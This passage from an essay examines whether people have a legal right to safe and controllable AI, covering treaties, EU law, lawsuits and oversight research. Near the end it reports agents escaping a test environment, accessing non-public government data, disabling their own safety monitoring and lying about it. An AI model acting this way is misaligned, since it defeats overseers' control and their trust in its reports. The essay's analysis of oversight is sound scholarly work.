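The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992, so it has a binding obligation under international law to respect and protect life. But it declared at the time that the Covenant's main articles are not "self-executing", meaning they have no effect in American courts unless Congress passes a law to implement them. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) that the Covenant does not itself create obligations that federal courts can enforce.

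The United States has also never accepted the procedure under which individuals can complain to the Human Rights Committee, so the woman could not use it against the American government. That government has long maintained, against the Committee's view, that it owes duties under the Covenant only to people on American territory. Australia has accepted the procedure, as the Torres Strait case shows, so she could in principle complain about her own government after trying the Australian courts. Both countries have accepted a separate procedure in which one state complains about another, but governments have avoided using it, and it leads at best to conciliation.

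After the Supreme Court ruled that Jessica Gonzales had no entitlement to police enforcement of her restraining order, she took her case to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. The Commission can examine the conduct of the United States even though the United States never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights. In 2011 it concluded that the United States had failed in its duty to protect her and her daughters. This showed that the American position was inconsistent with international human rights standards, but Gonzales still had no enforceable order, and the American government regards the Commission's recommendations as non-binding.

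Therefore, even if Druzin, Boute and Ramsden are right about the law, little might change in California. Other governments could use their argument to protest, and members of Congress might see it as a reason to vote for a regulator, but no court could use it to make the United States create one.

### What companies owe

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden accept that private developers currently have no legal obligation under human rights law to take precautions against an AI catastrophe. The main international standard for companies is the *UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). Under these principles, companies should avoid causing or contributing to human rights abuses and deal with those that occur. They should also try to prevent abuses directly linked to their operations, even if another business commits them.

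This requires a company to do more than refrain from abuses, because it cannot avoid contributing to them without knowing what its products do. Before setting its agents to work, OpenAI would have had to work out whose systems they could reach. But the principles are not legally binding, and each company decides how far to follow them. Shany found that some of the largest AI companies had only very general human rights policies, which don't specify which rights apply to which products. These companies also tend not to offer an independent body to hear complaints.

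A state can make such duties compulsory under its own law, and Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that it must. If an AI system carries out an attack that doesn't end humanity, they think the state must also investigate and prosecute the people responsible. In their view, someone who goes ahead despite a grave risk that he cannot measure should bear *more* responsibility for the result, so developers can't excuse themselves by saying, as they often do, that they can't predict what their models will do.

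### A treaty that is not yet in force

The Council of Europe, the organisation of 46 states that runs the European Court of Human Rights, has written the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024 and had 21 signatories by mid-June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Signing a treaty mostly expresses support for it, and a state takes on its full obligations only by ratifying.

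The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The European Union, which is not a member, ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In September it was still the only party, Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports. Since the treaty takes effect only after three months have passed from the required ratifications, it can't enter into force before 2027. Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer whose work Portfolio's article discusses, calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but so far it works mainly as a signal, and governments have gained some credit by signing without having to change much at home.

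The convention is less strict about companies than about governments. Under Article 3, its obligations apply to public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf. For all other private firms, each state must "address risks and impacts", but it may either apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". A state could therefore ratify the convention and still rely mostly on guidelines for its AI companies, so long as it could present these as appropriate.

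Article 3 also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception matters in the Medicare case because OpenAI had not released the agent. The convention probably does cover testing an agent that can get into a government's health statistics, but a company might not know that the agent can do this until it has. Activities that protect national security are outside the convention too.

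The treaty requires states to consider whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden criticise it for not addressing extinction specifically. The treaty creates no court to which the woman could complain. A conference of the parties would interpret the text and monitor how states apply it, but could not impose penalties.

### The White House accord

The American government has preferred promises to law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of supervision. Companies are to monitor their models during training and use, partly to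 keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees all three.

On 3 December the administration and the companies agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place.
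- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to have the board committee review its compliance.

These commitments would address what went wrong in the Medicare case more directly than most of the laws and treaties discussed so far, because they cover models in training. But each company picks its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. An auditor paid by the company, with no agreed test to apply, can find fault only as far as the company's own standards allow.

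The accord is not a law, and its text suggests only that it may make sense to turn the measures into law eventually. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The claim created by a promise normally belongs to whoever received the promise. If the companies made a promise to anyone in particular, it was to the administration, which could release them from it. The accord also does not meet the duty in *Öneryıldız*, which requires legislation and official supervision.

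A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. If a company falsely tells the public that an independent auditor is checking its models, a state may be able to sue it for deceiving people. Several lawsuits now before American courts are based on roughly this argument.

### The lawsuit in San Francisco

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court, asking it to stop the development of more advanced AI. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* names the plaintiffs as the Alliance for Secure AI, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative. The complaint emphasizes the companies' own statements, including a 2025 remark in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of a disastrous outcome at 25 percent.

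The complaint is based on Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unfair competition, rather than on the right to life. Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of violating three state public policies: that frontier AI should be developed safely, that businesses should not create a public nuisance, and that computer systems should be safe from unauthorised access. The plaintiffs also cite a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

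The choice of statute affects who can sue and over what. Since 2004, a private plaintiff under this law has had to show that it lost money or property because of the unfair practice, and the risk of being killed doesn't count as either. The groups therefore say that they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI, as Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar claim from a medical association in 2023. But this makes the groups' right to sue depend on the harm to their budgets, and they could not have sued under this statute over the danger to humanity alone.

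The complaint's reference to public nuisance comes closer to a right to safety. Lawyers traditionally define a public nuisance as an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public, such as the right to use a road or to breathe clean air. The public holds this right as a group, much as Raz thought groups could hold rights to public goods, and a public official normally enforces it. Common Dreams quotes the groups' lawyer, the former New Jersey attorney general Matthew Platkin, as saying companies cause a public nuisance by knowingly developing systems that pose catastrophic risk. Courts usually apply public nuisance law to things like polluted rivers, and a judge may doubt that it covers a disaster that hasn't happened.

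The plaintiffs want an immediate order forbidding each company to develop or deploy any system more capable than its most capable current one. Such an order would require the companies to refrain from something, so it fits the negative view better than the positive one. It would leave the current models in use, including some of the kind that have already broken into other people's computers. A judge would also have to decide how to measure capability, and might well feel, as American judges have felt about police budgets, that such decisions belong to legislators. No ruling had been reported by early December.

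Public officials have brought similar cases. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. After Florida filed the motion, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over a July attack in which its agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The suit alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight", according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). The state relies on the same unfair competition law and on public nuisance,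 but unlike a private group, an attorney general doesn't have to show that he lost money.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the California complaint also cites the Australian breach, in which OpenAI accessed non-public data from government websites in June. The state is seeking court orders against OpenAI, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 for each violation. If California wins, a judge might order OpenAI to contain its agents properly, which would make the woman in Australia safer. But the penalties would go to public funds in California, and if OpenAI disobeyed the order, it would be up to California to complain.

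## What oversight laws demand, and whether oversight works

The judge in California's case against OpenAI may eventually have to decide what proper oversight is, as the European Union has already tried to do in its AI Act. The Act requires companies to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them, and Article 14 sets out what the overseers must be able to do. The law protects people only if overseers can do these things, and the evidence so far suggests that they often can't.

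### What Article 14 requires

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) summarises the Act's two lists of high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, education, policing, migration and the courts. Annex I covers products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, where the AI is the product or one of its safety components.

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the main duty falls on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. It must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The measures have to match the system's risks and its autonomy. A provider can build them in, leave them to the deployer (say, an employer that uses the system to rank job applicants), or do both.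 The deployer's overseers must then be able to do five things, so far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- halt the system safely, with a stop button or something similar

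Although the article is titled "Human oversight", the last two abilities are forms of control, because they can prevent a failure. They are also the easiest for a provider to supply, since it can build in a stop button but can't ensure that the overseer is alert. People who know about automation bias may still have it.

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law, even though those are the settings where a false match is most likely to get someone arrested or deported.

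The Act's recitals explain the law without adding duties to it, and one of them calls for more than a stop button. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, a high-risk system should, where appropriate, have built-in limits that it cannot override. These limits matter more for an AI agent than for a program that ranks applicants, which is unlikely to look for a way around them.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers. They must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. An employer that expected a junior clerk to approve 400 rankings a day, and reprimanded her for every override, would be unlikely to meet that standard. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think a system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, they must tell the provider and the authorities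 and suspend its use.

### When it applies

None of these duties applies yet. High-risk systems in Annex III were due to come under Article 14 in August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed this to 2 December 2027 and moved the date for Annex I systems to 2 August 2028. The legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Legal 500 points out that the new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again.

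Many systems will be exempt for longer, because the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that installs a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and leaves its design alone may never have to comply. Systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Private companies therefore have a reason to keep an old system instead of improving it.

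Article 14 also would not have applied to the Medicare breach, even if Australia had been in the EU, because it covers high-risk systems in use and OpenAI was still training and testing its agent.

### The right to a human decision

European law restricted fully automated decisions long before the AI Act, such as when an employer's system rejects a job applicant and nobody at the company reads her application. Shany traces this restriction to a French law of 1978, which banned certain decisions about human conduct that relied solely on automated profiling. The current version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, national legislation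 and consent, but in some of these cases the person can still ask for a human to step in so that she can contest the result.

Similar rights exist in Chinese law, in some American states and in an African Union treaty that entered into force in 2023. Shany thinks a new human right is emerging from them, although they vary in how much human involvement they require. Some ban certain decisions, while others let people opt out or appeal. Supporters of such a right worry that machines make arbitrary decisions that nobody has to answer for, and that the person concerned has no part in them. They also object that an algorithm judges people by their "data shadows", without empathy.

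*The right to human decision*, a 2026 conference paper, divides the proposals in much the same way, and the differences between them significantly affect what a person can claim.

*Review* lets the applicant appeal the system's decision to a person who has the final say. In Hohfeld's terms, she has a claim, and the employer has a positive duty to provide a reviewer. Review helps her only after the system has rejected her, so it is oversight rather than control.

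*Opting out* lets her ask for a human to make the initial decision. This gives her a power as well as a claim, because the employer owes her a human decision only once she asks for one. Opting out is of little use if she must wait six months for a human decision when the system would decide in a minute.

*Excluding machines* means banning them from a certain kind of decision, such as sentencing. The ban protects people who would never think to object, but it also takes the choice away from a defendant who would rather face an algorithm than a judge she believes is prejudiced. A will theorist would say that the ban gives her no right, because she can't waive it.

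All three forms depend on telling a human decision from a machine's. According to the conference paper, this may not always be possible, and teams of humans and AI will probably make it harder. A manager who clicks "confirm" under every ranking is involved in the decision only in name. The EU's Court of Justice addressed part of this problem in 2023, when it held that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

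Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that under a European Commission proposal, the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early draft by the member states dropped this change. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that the member states have since agreed on a negotiating position, but talks with the European Parliament can't begin until Parliament's members agree on their own.

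### What the affected person can demand

The two European laws give the rejected applicant quite different things.

| Rule | Who owes the duty | What she can demand for herself |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | The provider | Nothing directly |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The employer | To know that a high-risk system is helping to decide about her |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The employer | An explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision |
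| GDPR, Article 22 | The employer | That a machine alone does not decide, or, under some exceptions, that a human hears her challenge |

Article 14 resembles the mandatory arrest law in *Castle Rock* because it gives the provider a duty but doesn't mention any claim the applicant has. She can complain to a regulator, which decides whether to act.

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives her a claim of her own to a clear and meaningful explanation if the decision significantly affects her in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The EU did not list this article among those it postponed. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear how useful it is before then.

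None of these personal claims would help the woman in Australia, even if she were in Europe, because they all belong to people about whom an organisation has made a decision. OpenAI's agent made no decision about her when it entered the Medicare portal, and an agent that shut down her hospital's computers wouldn't be making one either. For such dangers, European law relies on duties like the one in Article 14, which bind companies but give her no claim.

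### Whether people can do the job

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could depart from an algorithm's advice, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green found little evidence that people could do what the policies expected of them. He also thought the policies did harm, because a government could defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who supervised it. He wanted agencies to show that an algorithm was appropriate and that their form of oversight worked, and to win public approval, before using the algorithm.

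The survey is old by AI standards and covered government algorithms that mostly produced scores and recommendations, but the psychological problem it described persists. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (Crafa and Scantamburlo, 2025) reports that some studies find people rely too much on automated systems, while others find people distrust them even when they are more accurate than human forecasters. This makes the problem hard to fix with a warning, because telling people to be more sceptical would help the first group but deepen the distrust of the second.

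Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, gives a striking example of over-reliance. In a 2016 experiment, a robot guided people through a simulated fire. Every participant followed it, although there was a clearly marked way out and the robot had malfunctioned earlier. (The experiment was small. It had 26 participants, and only half of them had seen the robot go wrong.)

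Oversight is also difficult because people who watch a reliable machine for a long time get worse at noticing when it fails. Psychologists call this vigilance decrement. Htin uses it to explain the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, whose pilots failed to monitor their engine instruments for several minutes after the autothrottle malfunctioned. He also applies it to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was streaming a television programme. Uber reached a settlement with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Htin calls such a person a "liability sponge" because she absorbs the blame for a system that she was badly placed to supervise. Even if the driver behaved badly, one can agree that Uber had given her a job that people are poor at.

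The obvious remedy is to help overseers. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested one kind of help in an online experiment in which 274 people each supervised an autonomous delivery drone. Participants watched ten 40-second videos of flights in which something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Six possible actions then appeared, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group. The safe action was always available except in the last round, when every action ended in a crash.

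Overseers with only one action available made better and faster decisions than the others in the first nine rounds. But after the final crash, they felt less responsible for it, and felt they had understood less and done less to cause it. They did not shift the blame to the AI's developer, whom all the groups held about equally responsible.

The improvement in accuracy is unimpressive because it was almost automatic. People whose only available action was the safe one could fail only by rejecting it or running out of time, and people rejected all the actions in fewer than 2 percent of cases. The improvement shows that a perfect AI makes good decisions, but it doesn't show that the AI makes people better overseers. The groups with two and four actions are more informative. The AI had removed up to four bad options for them, yet the experiment detected no improvement over people who had all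 six.

In the last round, no one in any group could have saved the drone, yet people who had been given a choice felt more responsible. An employer could exploit this by giving its overseers a choice between options that make no difference. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and argue that they should not satisfy the AI Act.

The participants were not drone operators, and nothing real was at stake. Professionals might well do better, but they would have to stay alert through hours in which nothing happened, which is harder than paying attention for 40 seconds.

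Crafa and Scantamburlo try to improve the overseers themselves. In 2024 they ran three pilot studies, one in a company, one with researchers and one with students, using exercises that draw on how early monastic communities made decisions. Each participant read about an AI application, wrote down its risks and chose the most important one. They then sat in a circle and read their notes aloud while the others listened without comment. These exercises may well help people see what is at stake in using a system, but noticing a wrong ranking after checking hundreds in a day is a different skill.

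Whether a second overseer can make up for the failings of the first depends on why the first one fails. Manheim and Homewood distinguish overseers who are fallible from those who don't understand the system well enough to recognise a given kind of failure. More review helps with fallibility but not with a lack of understanding. For example, two people who check a face match might each miss one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. But if each misses the false matches that really do look like the suspect, they will miss the same ones, and the second person adds nothing.

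Some designs seem more promising. Htin suggests "friction", making the overseer do some work before seeing the machine's answer. A judge might have to write down her reasons for a sentence before seeing the risk score, then explain any disagreement with it. He would also train overseers on cases where the system fails, just as railways have to teach staff the limits of automatic train control. Both ideas make oversight slower and more expensive, which partly defeats the purpose of buying the system.

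### Agents and frontier models

All of these examples include a moment when somebody can say no, but an agent's work often has no such moment. Baum and colleagues argue that an agent takes a stream of small actions that may each be harmless but together do serious damage, and that someone who looks only at the overall pattern may see the damage too late. This is partly why they want the overseer to set limits in advance, including when the agent must stop and ask.

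They acknowledge that this can also fail. The overseer may specify the wrong limits, the agent may misinterpret them or not comply, and she may miss the failure when she inspects the logs. A manager can ask a human assistant whether he understands why a rule matters and correct him if he doesn't, but an agent's answer to the same question doesn't guarantee that it will behave accordingly.

OpenAI's disclosures suggest that this is already a practical problem. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two further cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said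 this might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

We can't tell from nineteen cases among an enormous number of runs how often agents misbehave, and a company that looks harder will find more. The two monitoring cases are worrying because an agent that weakens monitoring can keep even a conscientious overseer from seeing what it does.

Outsiders can also check the developer. In October 2026 METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published a review of part of a risk report by Anthropic. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. METR called the report "far from adequate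 for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic showed METR but left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Oversight succeeded here in one respect, because reviewers with access to private material found a weakness the public couldn't have found. But METR had no power to make Anthropic fix it. If METR's best guess is right, people are safe from Anthropic's models mostly because the models' abilities are still limited, which is not a result of oversight.

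### What a review is worth

If oversight often fails, is a company still negligent when it leaves it out? American courts often answer such questions with a formula from the judge Learned Hand, who set it out in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A person is negligent if she fails to take a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

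B < P × L

Suppose a human review of an agent would cost a company $2 million, and without it there is a 1 percent chance of a failure that causes a $500 million loss. The expected loss without review is 0.01 × $500 million = $5 million. If the review would prevent every failure, it would save $5 million in expectation, and the company would be negligent to skip it. If the review would catch only one failure in ten, it would save 0.1 × $5 million = $0.5 million, and the company could skip it without being negligent. The review has to catch at least 40 percent of failures to be worth its cost.

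Under the formula, the company doesn't have to provide a bad review, but the injured can still point to a better precaution it should have taken, so the result is less perverse than it looks. If a sealed test environment costs $3 million and prevents nine failures in ten, it saves $4.5 million in expected losses, so the company owes people that environment. The remaining expected loss is then $0.5 million, so even a perfect human review would no longer be worth $2 million. In general, the formula favours whatever precaution works best for the money, and the evidence so far suggests that this will often not be human review.

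The larger difficulty is that nobody can measure a new model's chance of failure precisely enough to tell 0.3 percent from 1 percent. At 0.3 percent, the expected loss falls to $1.5 million and the company needn't pay for even a perfect review. The company that would have to pay is also usually the one making the estimate. The burden can be just as uncertain. Htin imagines a hospital that buys a system because it detects tumours from patterns no doctor can see, and then asks doctors to check its results. The burden of doing that properly is practically infinite. He fears that courts will respond by treating an accident as proof that somebody was careless.

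He proposes replacing the vague duty of oversight with duties that a court can check. A deployer would have to design the overseer's job around what people can do. A developer whose system caused unexplained harm would count as negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Both would report failures to a central database, so that over time people would know what P is. This is an improvement, but Green's work gives reason to worry about the defence for developers who follow a standard, because a company can have complete documents and still have overseers who don't notice problems.

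### Why the formula is not the whole test

People who think in terms of rights have a deeper objection, which would remain even if everyone knew the numbers. The formula adds up losses regardless of who bears them. A $500 million loss could be 50 deaths, valued at $10 million each, or 5 million customers losing $100 each. A contractualist would reject treating these as equal, because nobody who loses $100 has a complaint nearly as strong as that of someone who dies.

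It also weighs the company's savings against other people's lives as if both belonged to the same person. Someone who decides not to spend $2 million on her own safety bears the risk herself, but when a company decides not to spend it on the safety of hospital patients, the company keeps the money and the patients bear the risk. If the review was not worth its cost and a patient dies, negligence law treats her death as bad luck and her family gets nothing. Under McCarthy's lottery rule, the company would owe them compensation whether or not it had been careless. Corrective justice, which Htin mentions as an alternative account of negligence, also starts from the relation between the person who did the harm and the person who suffered it, rather than from whether society benefited overall.

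The formula is least attractive when the precaution is leaving the system switched off. The burden is then the profit the company gives up. If the agent would earn $3 million and no other precaution works, the company must leave it off, because $3 million is less than the expected loss of $5 million. If the agent would earn $50 million, the company may run it. The right to safety then disappears when the product is profitable enough, which doesn't fit Dworkin's comparison of rights to trumps.

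But a rights theorist can't ignore costs either, because that would rule out even ordinary products such as toasters. The formula seems most useful for choosing between precautions, such as a review or a sealed environment, once it is clear that a company may expose people to a risk at all, on Hansson's terms or someone else's. It can't establish whether the people at risk had a claim that the company not run the system in the first place.

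### If nobody can control the system

Most philosophers accept some version of "ought implies can", the principle that nobody has a duty to do what she cannot do. If no one knows how to control a certain AI system adequately, it seems that no one can have a duty to control it. What happens, then, to the claim of the people the system endangers?

One answer is that the duty lapses. This is plainly right for some people. A doctor who has to verify a pattern that human eyes can't see does not wrong the patient by missing a mistake, and blaming her only protects whoever gave her the task. Some would extend this to companies, arguing that a developer that has tried every known method has done all it can and so has wronged nobody. There is also a practical argument for this answer. If every developer is in breach of a duty that none of them can meet, the law no longer distinguishes careful developers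 from reckless ones, and the careful ones have less reason to stay careful.

The other answer is that the duty becomes a duty not to build the system, or not to deploy it. A childminder who can't watch thirty toddlers at once can still be to blame when one wanders into the road, because she didn't have to accept thirty. Similarly, a company that can't control its system can still leave it off, so "ought implies can" excuses the company only if it could do neither.

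The AI Act seems to take the second answer, at least for high-risk systems. Article 14 applies the qualifier "technically feasible" only to the measures that a provider builds into the system, not to the requirement that people can effectively oversee it. Read literally, the Act bars anyone from selling a high-risk system that nobody can effectively oversee. The duty of deployers to suspend a system that may be dangerous supports this reading.

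Manheim and Homewood explain why the question could arise for general-purpose systems in particular. In control theory, the branch of engineering that keeps machines such as fuel pumps within limits, engineers need to know the system and get enough feedback from it to control it. An agent that can do almost anything, in surroundings that keep changing, meets neither condition very well. Manheim and Homewood report disagreement about whether robust control of frontier AI is unsolved or impossible in principle. They also cite Mitchell and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that nobody should build fully autonomous general systems. The Statement on Superintelligence makes a similar demand about a more distant technology.

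A company may reply that its rivals will build the system anyway. That doesn't make it unable to refrain. It means that refraining may not make anyone safer, which is a reason for governments to bind all the companies at once, but no reason to think that each company lacks the duty. (The childminder can't defend herself by saying that the one next door would have taken all thirty.)

A better objection is that nothing is perfectly controllable, so the second answer might forbid nearly everything. For example, nobody can recall a weak chatbot whose weights are public, but that is no reason to have forbidden it. Defenders of the second answer therefore have to say that it applies only when the remaining danger is too great. They must then say how much danger is too much, and the principle that "ought" implies "can" does not help answer that.

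The second answer looks right before release, when a company can nearly always choose not to release a model. Once a developer has published a model that it can neither control nor withdraw, its duty to control the model lapses, but it remains responsible. Baum and colleagues defend strict moral answerability, under which the person an agent works for must answer for what it does even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. The developer also had an earlier opportunity, and a much better one than that person had.

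If METR is right that Anthropic's models were low-risk mainly because their capabilities were limited, both answers allow the company to run them. The answers differ when a developer has a model that could cause a catastrophe and its evidence of control is no better than Anthropic's was in July. Under the first answer, the developer could run the model but would owe the public its best efforts while doing so, whereas the second would require it to leave the model switched off until the evidence improved.

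## Rights that pull the other way

A company that keeps a model switched off until it has better evidence that it can control the model prevents it from harming anyone, but also denies people its benefits. Suppose the model could have diagnosed a patient's illness in time to save her. Her interest in staying alive is as strong as that of the woman in Australia, so it might give her a claim too. People who build AI, people who confide in it and perhaps one day AI systems themselves may also have claims that limit what a right to safe and controllable AI can require.

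### The claim to benefit

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) claims that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, which means actually receiving goods, services or money rather than having a theoretical chance of getting them. The paper introduces this claim with two cases. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in difficult births, but kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Volvo, by contrast, let other carmakers copy the three-point seat belt, which one of its engineers invented in 1959, without paying royalties.

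Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, who both work at Google DeepMind, offer five arguments:

- People have human rights to things like health and education, which now depend on technology.
- Someone who can do enormous good at little cost to herself ought to do it.
- It is unfair that a person's place of birth largely determines how her life goes, and sharing technology would reduce the unfairness.
- Inventors rely on knowledge and labour from all over the world, so they owe something in return.
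- The rules of the world economy treat many people unjustly, and those who profit from the rules should help to put this right.

Most of these arguments have gaps. The argument from human rights no longer applies once everyone has the essentials, and the argument from shared knowledge may not cover infants or the inhabitants of remote islands, who may have contributed nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that together the arguments cover most cases, but they claim to offer only a *pro tanto* argument, which other considerations can outweigh. The duty falls on states and, where states fail, on whoever can help, which may include the developers.

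This claim rarely conflicts with safety, because it mostly concerns who gets a share of a technology. The right to safety concerns which systems anybody may run, so a developer can honour both by sharing its safe systems widely. Sharing might also help the developer justify the risks it imposes, since Hansson permits such risks only within a system that gives everyone a fair share of the advantages.

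Shany builds safety into his proposed right of access to AI, which covers only systems that are "reasonably available and cleared for use". He also lets states restrict access on safety grounds and phase it in as their means allow. Under this right, a patient would have no claim to a system that regulators are still testing.

### A duty to automate

In *Automation Rights*, the American law professor Lobel (2024) makes the more demanding claim that when a machine outperforms people, people should have a right to demand it and organisations should have a duty to use it. In some circumstances, she argues, the law should even forbid humans to intervene. She complains that hundreds of bills and reports would restrain AI, while virtually none would require it where it has proved safest.

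One of Lobel's examples is a 2023 California bill that would have required a human safety driver in every self-driving truck. She approves of the governor's veto, partly because a human who can override the truck may make the road less safe. The research on vigilance decrement partly supports her view. She also points to aviation, where aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on.

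Lobel's evidence doesn't always support her conclusion. She cites an official American figure that human error accounts for 94 percent of serious crashes, but this doesn't show how many crashes a machine would cause. The aviation rule is also milder than a ban on intervention, because the pilots stay in the cockpit and can disconnect the autopilot if it fails. Lobel's method is more careful than these examples. She wants regulators to compare machines with people on performance, reach, explainability, detection of failures, prospects for improvement and legal liability. If a machine does better in that comparison, a patient or passenger has a good claim to it, for the same reason that she has a claim to working brakes.

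Such a claim supports safe AI and conflicts only with some ideas of *controllable* AI. If a truck drives more safely without a human driver, requiring one gives that person control but makes everyone else less safe. The freedom view requires that the public be able to stop the company, not that someone in the cab be able to take the wheel. A regulator can order a fleet of trucks off the road whether or not anyone is inside them.

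Lobel's duty conflicts more directly with the right to a human decision. She mentions experiments in which patients were willing to accept worse care to have a human decide, and she regards this as irrational. Perhaps it is, but patients may refuse an operation for a bad reason, and it's hard to see why they may not also refuse a machine's diagnosis, so long as only their own health is at stake. This argument doesn't cover a truck driver who insists on steering, because other people's safety is also at stake.

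### A death during the delay

Lobel is right that delay has victims. Suppose a proper test of a new system for emergency departments takes six months, and the system would save 500 lives in that time if it worked as intended. There is a 10 percent chance that it has a hidden fault, which would kill 10,000 patients in those six months and which the test would find. On average, releasing the system now would save 0.9 × 500 = 450 lives and kill 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000 patients, so the government should insist on the test. But nine times out of ten, the test will find no fault, and 500 people will have died because the system was delayed.

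The government did more than fail to help these patients, because it stopped a willing hospital from using something that would have saved them. This matters on the negative view, where it might otherwise seem that nobody wronged them, since they died of their illnesses. If a state that forbids people to protect themselves takes on some responsibility for protecting them, it has some responsibility for these patients too.

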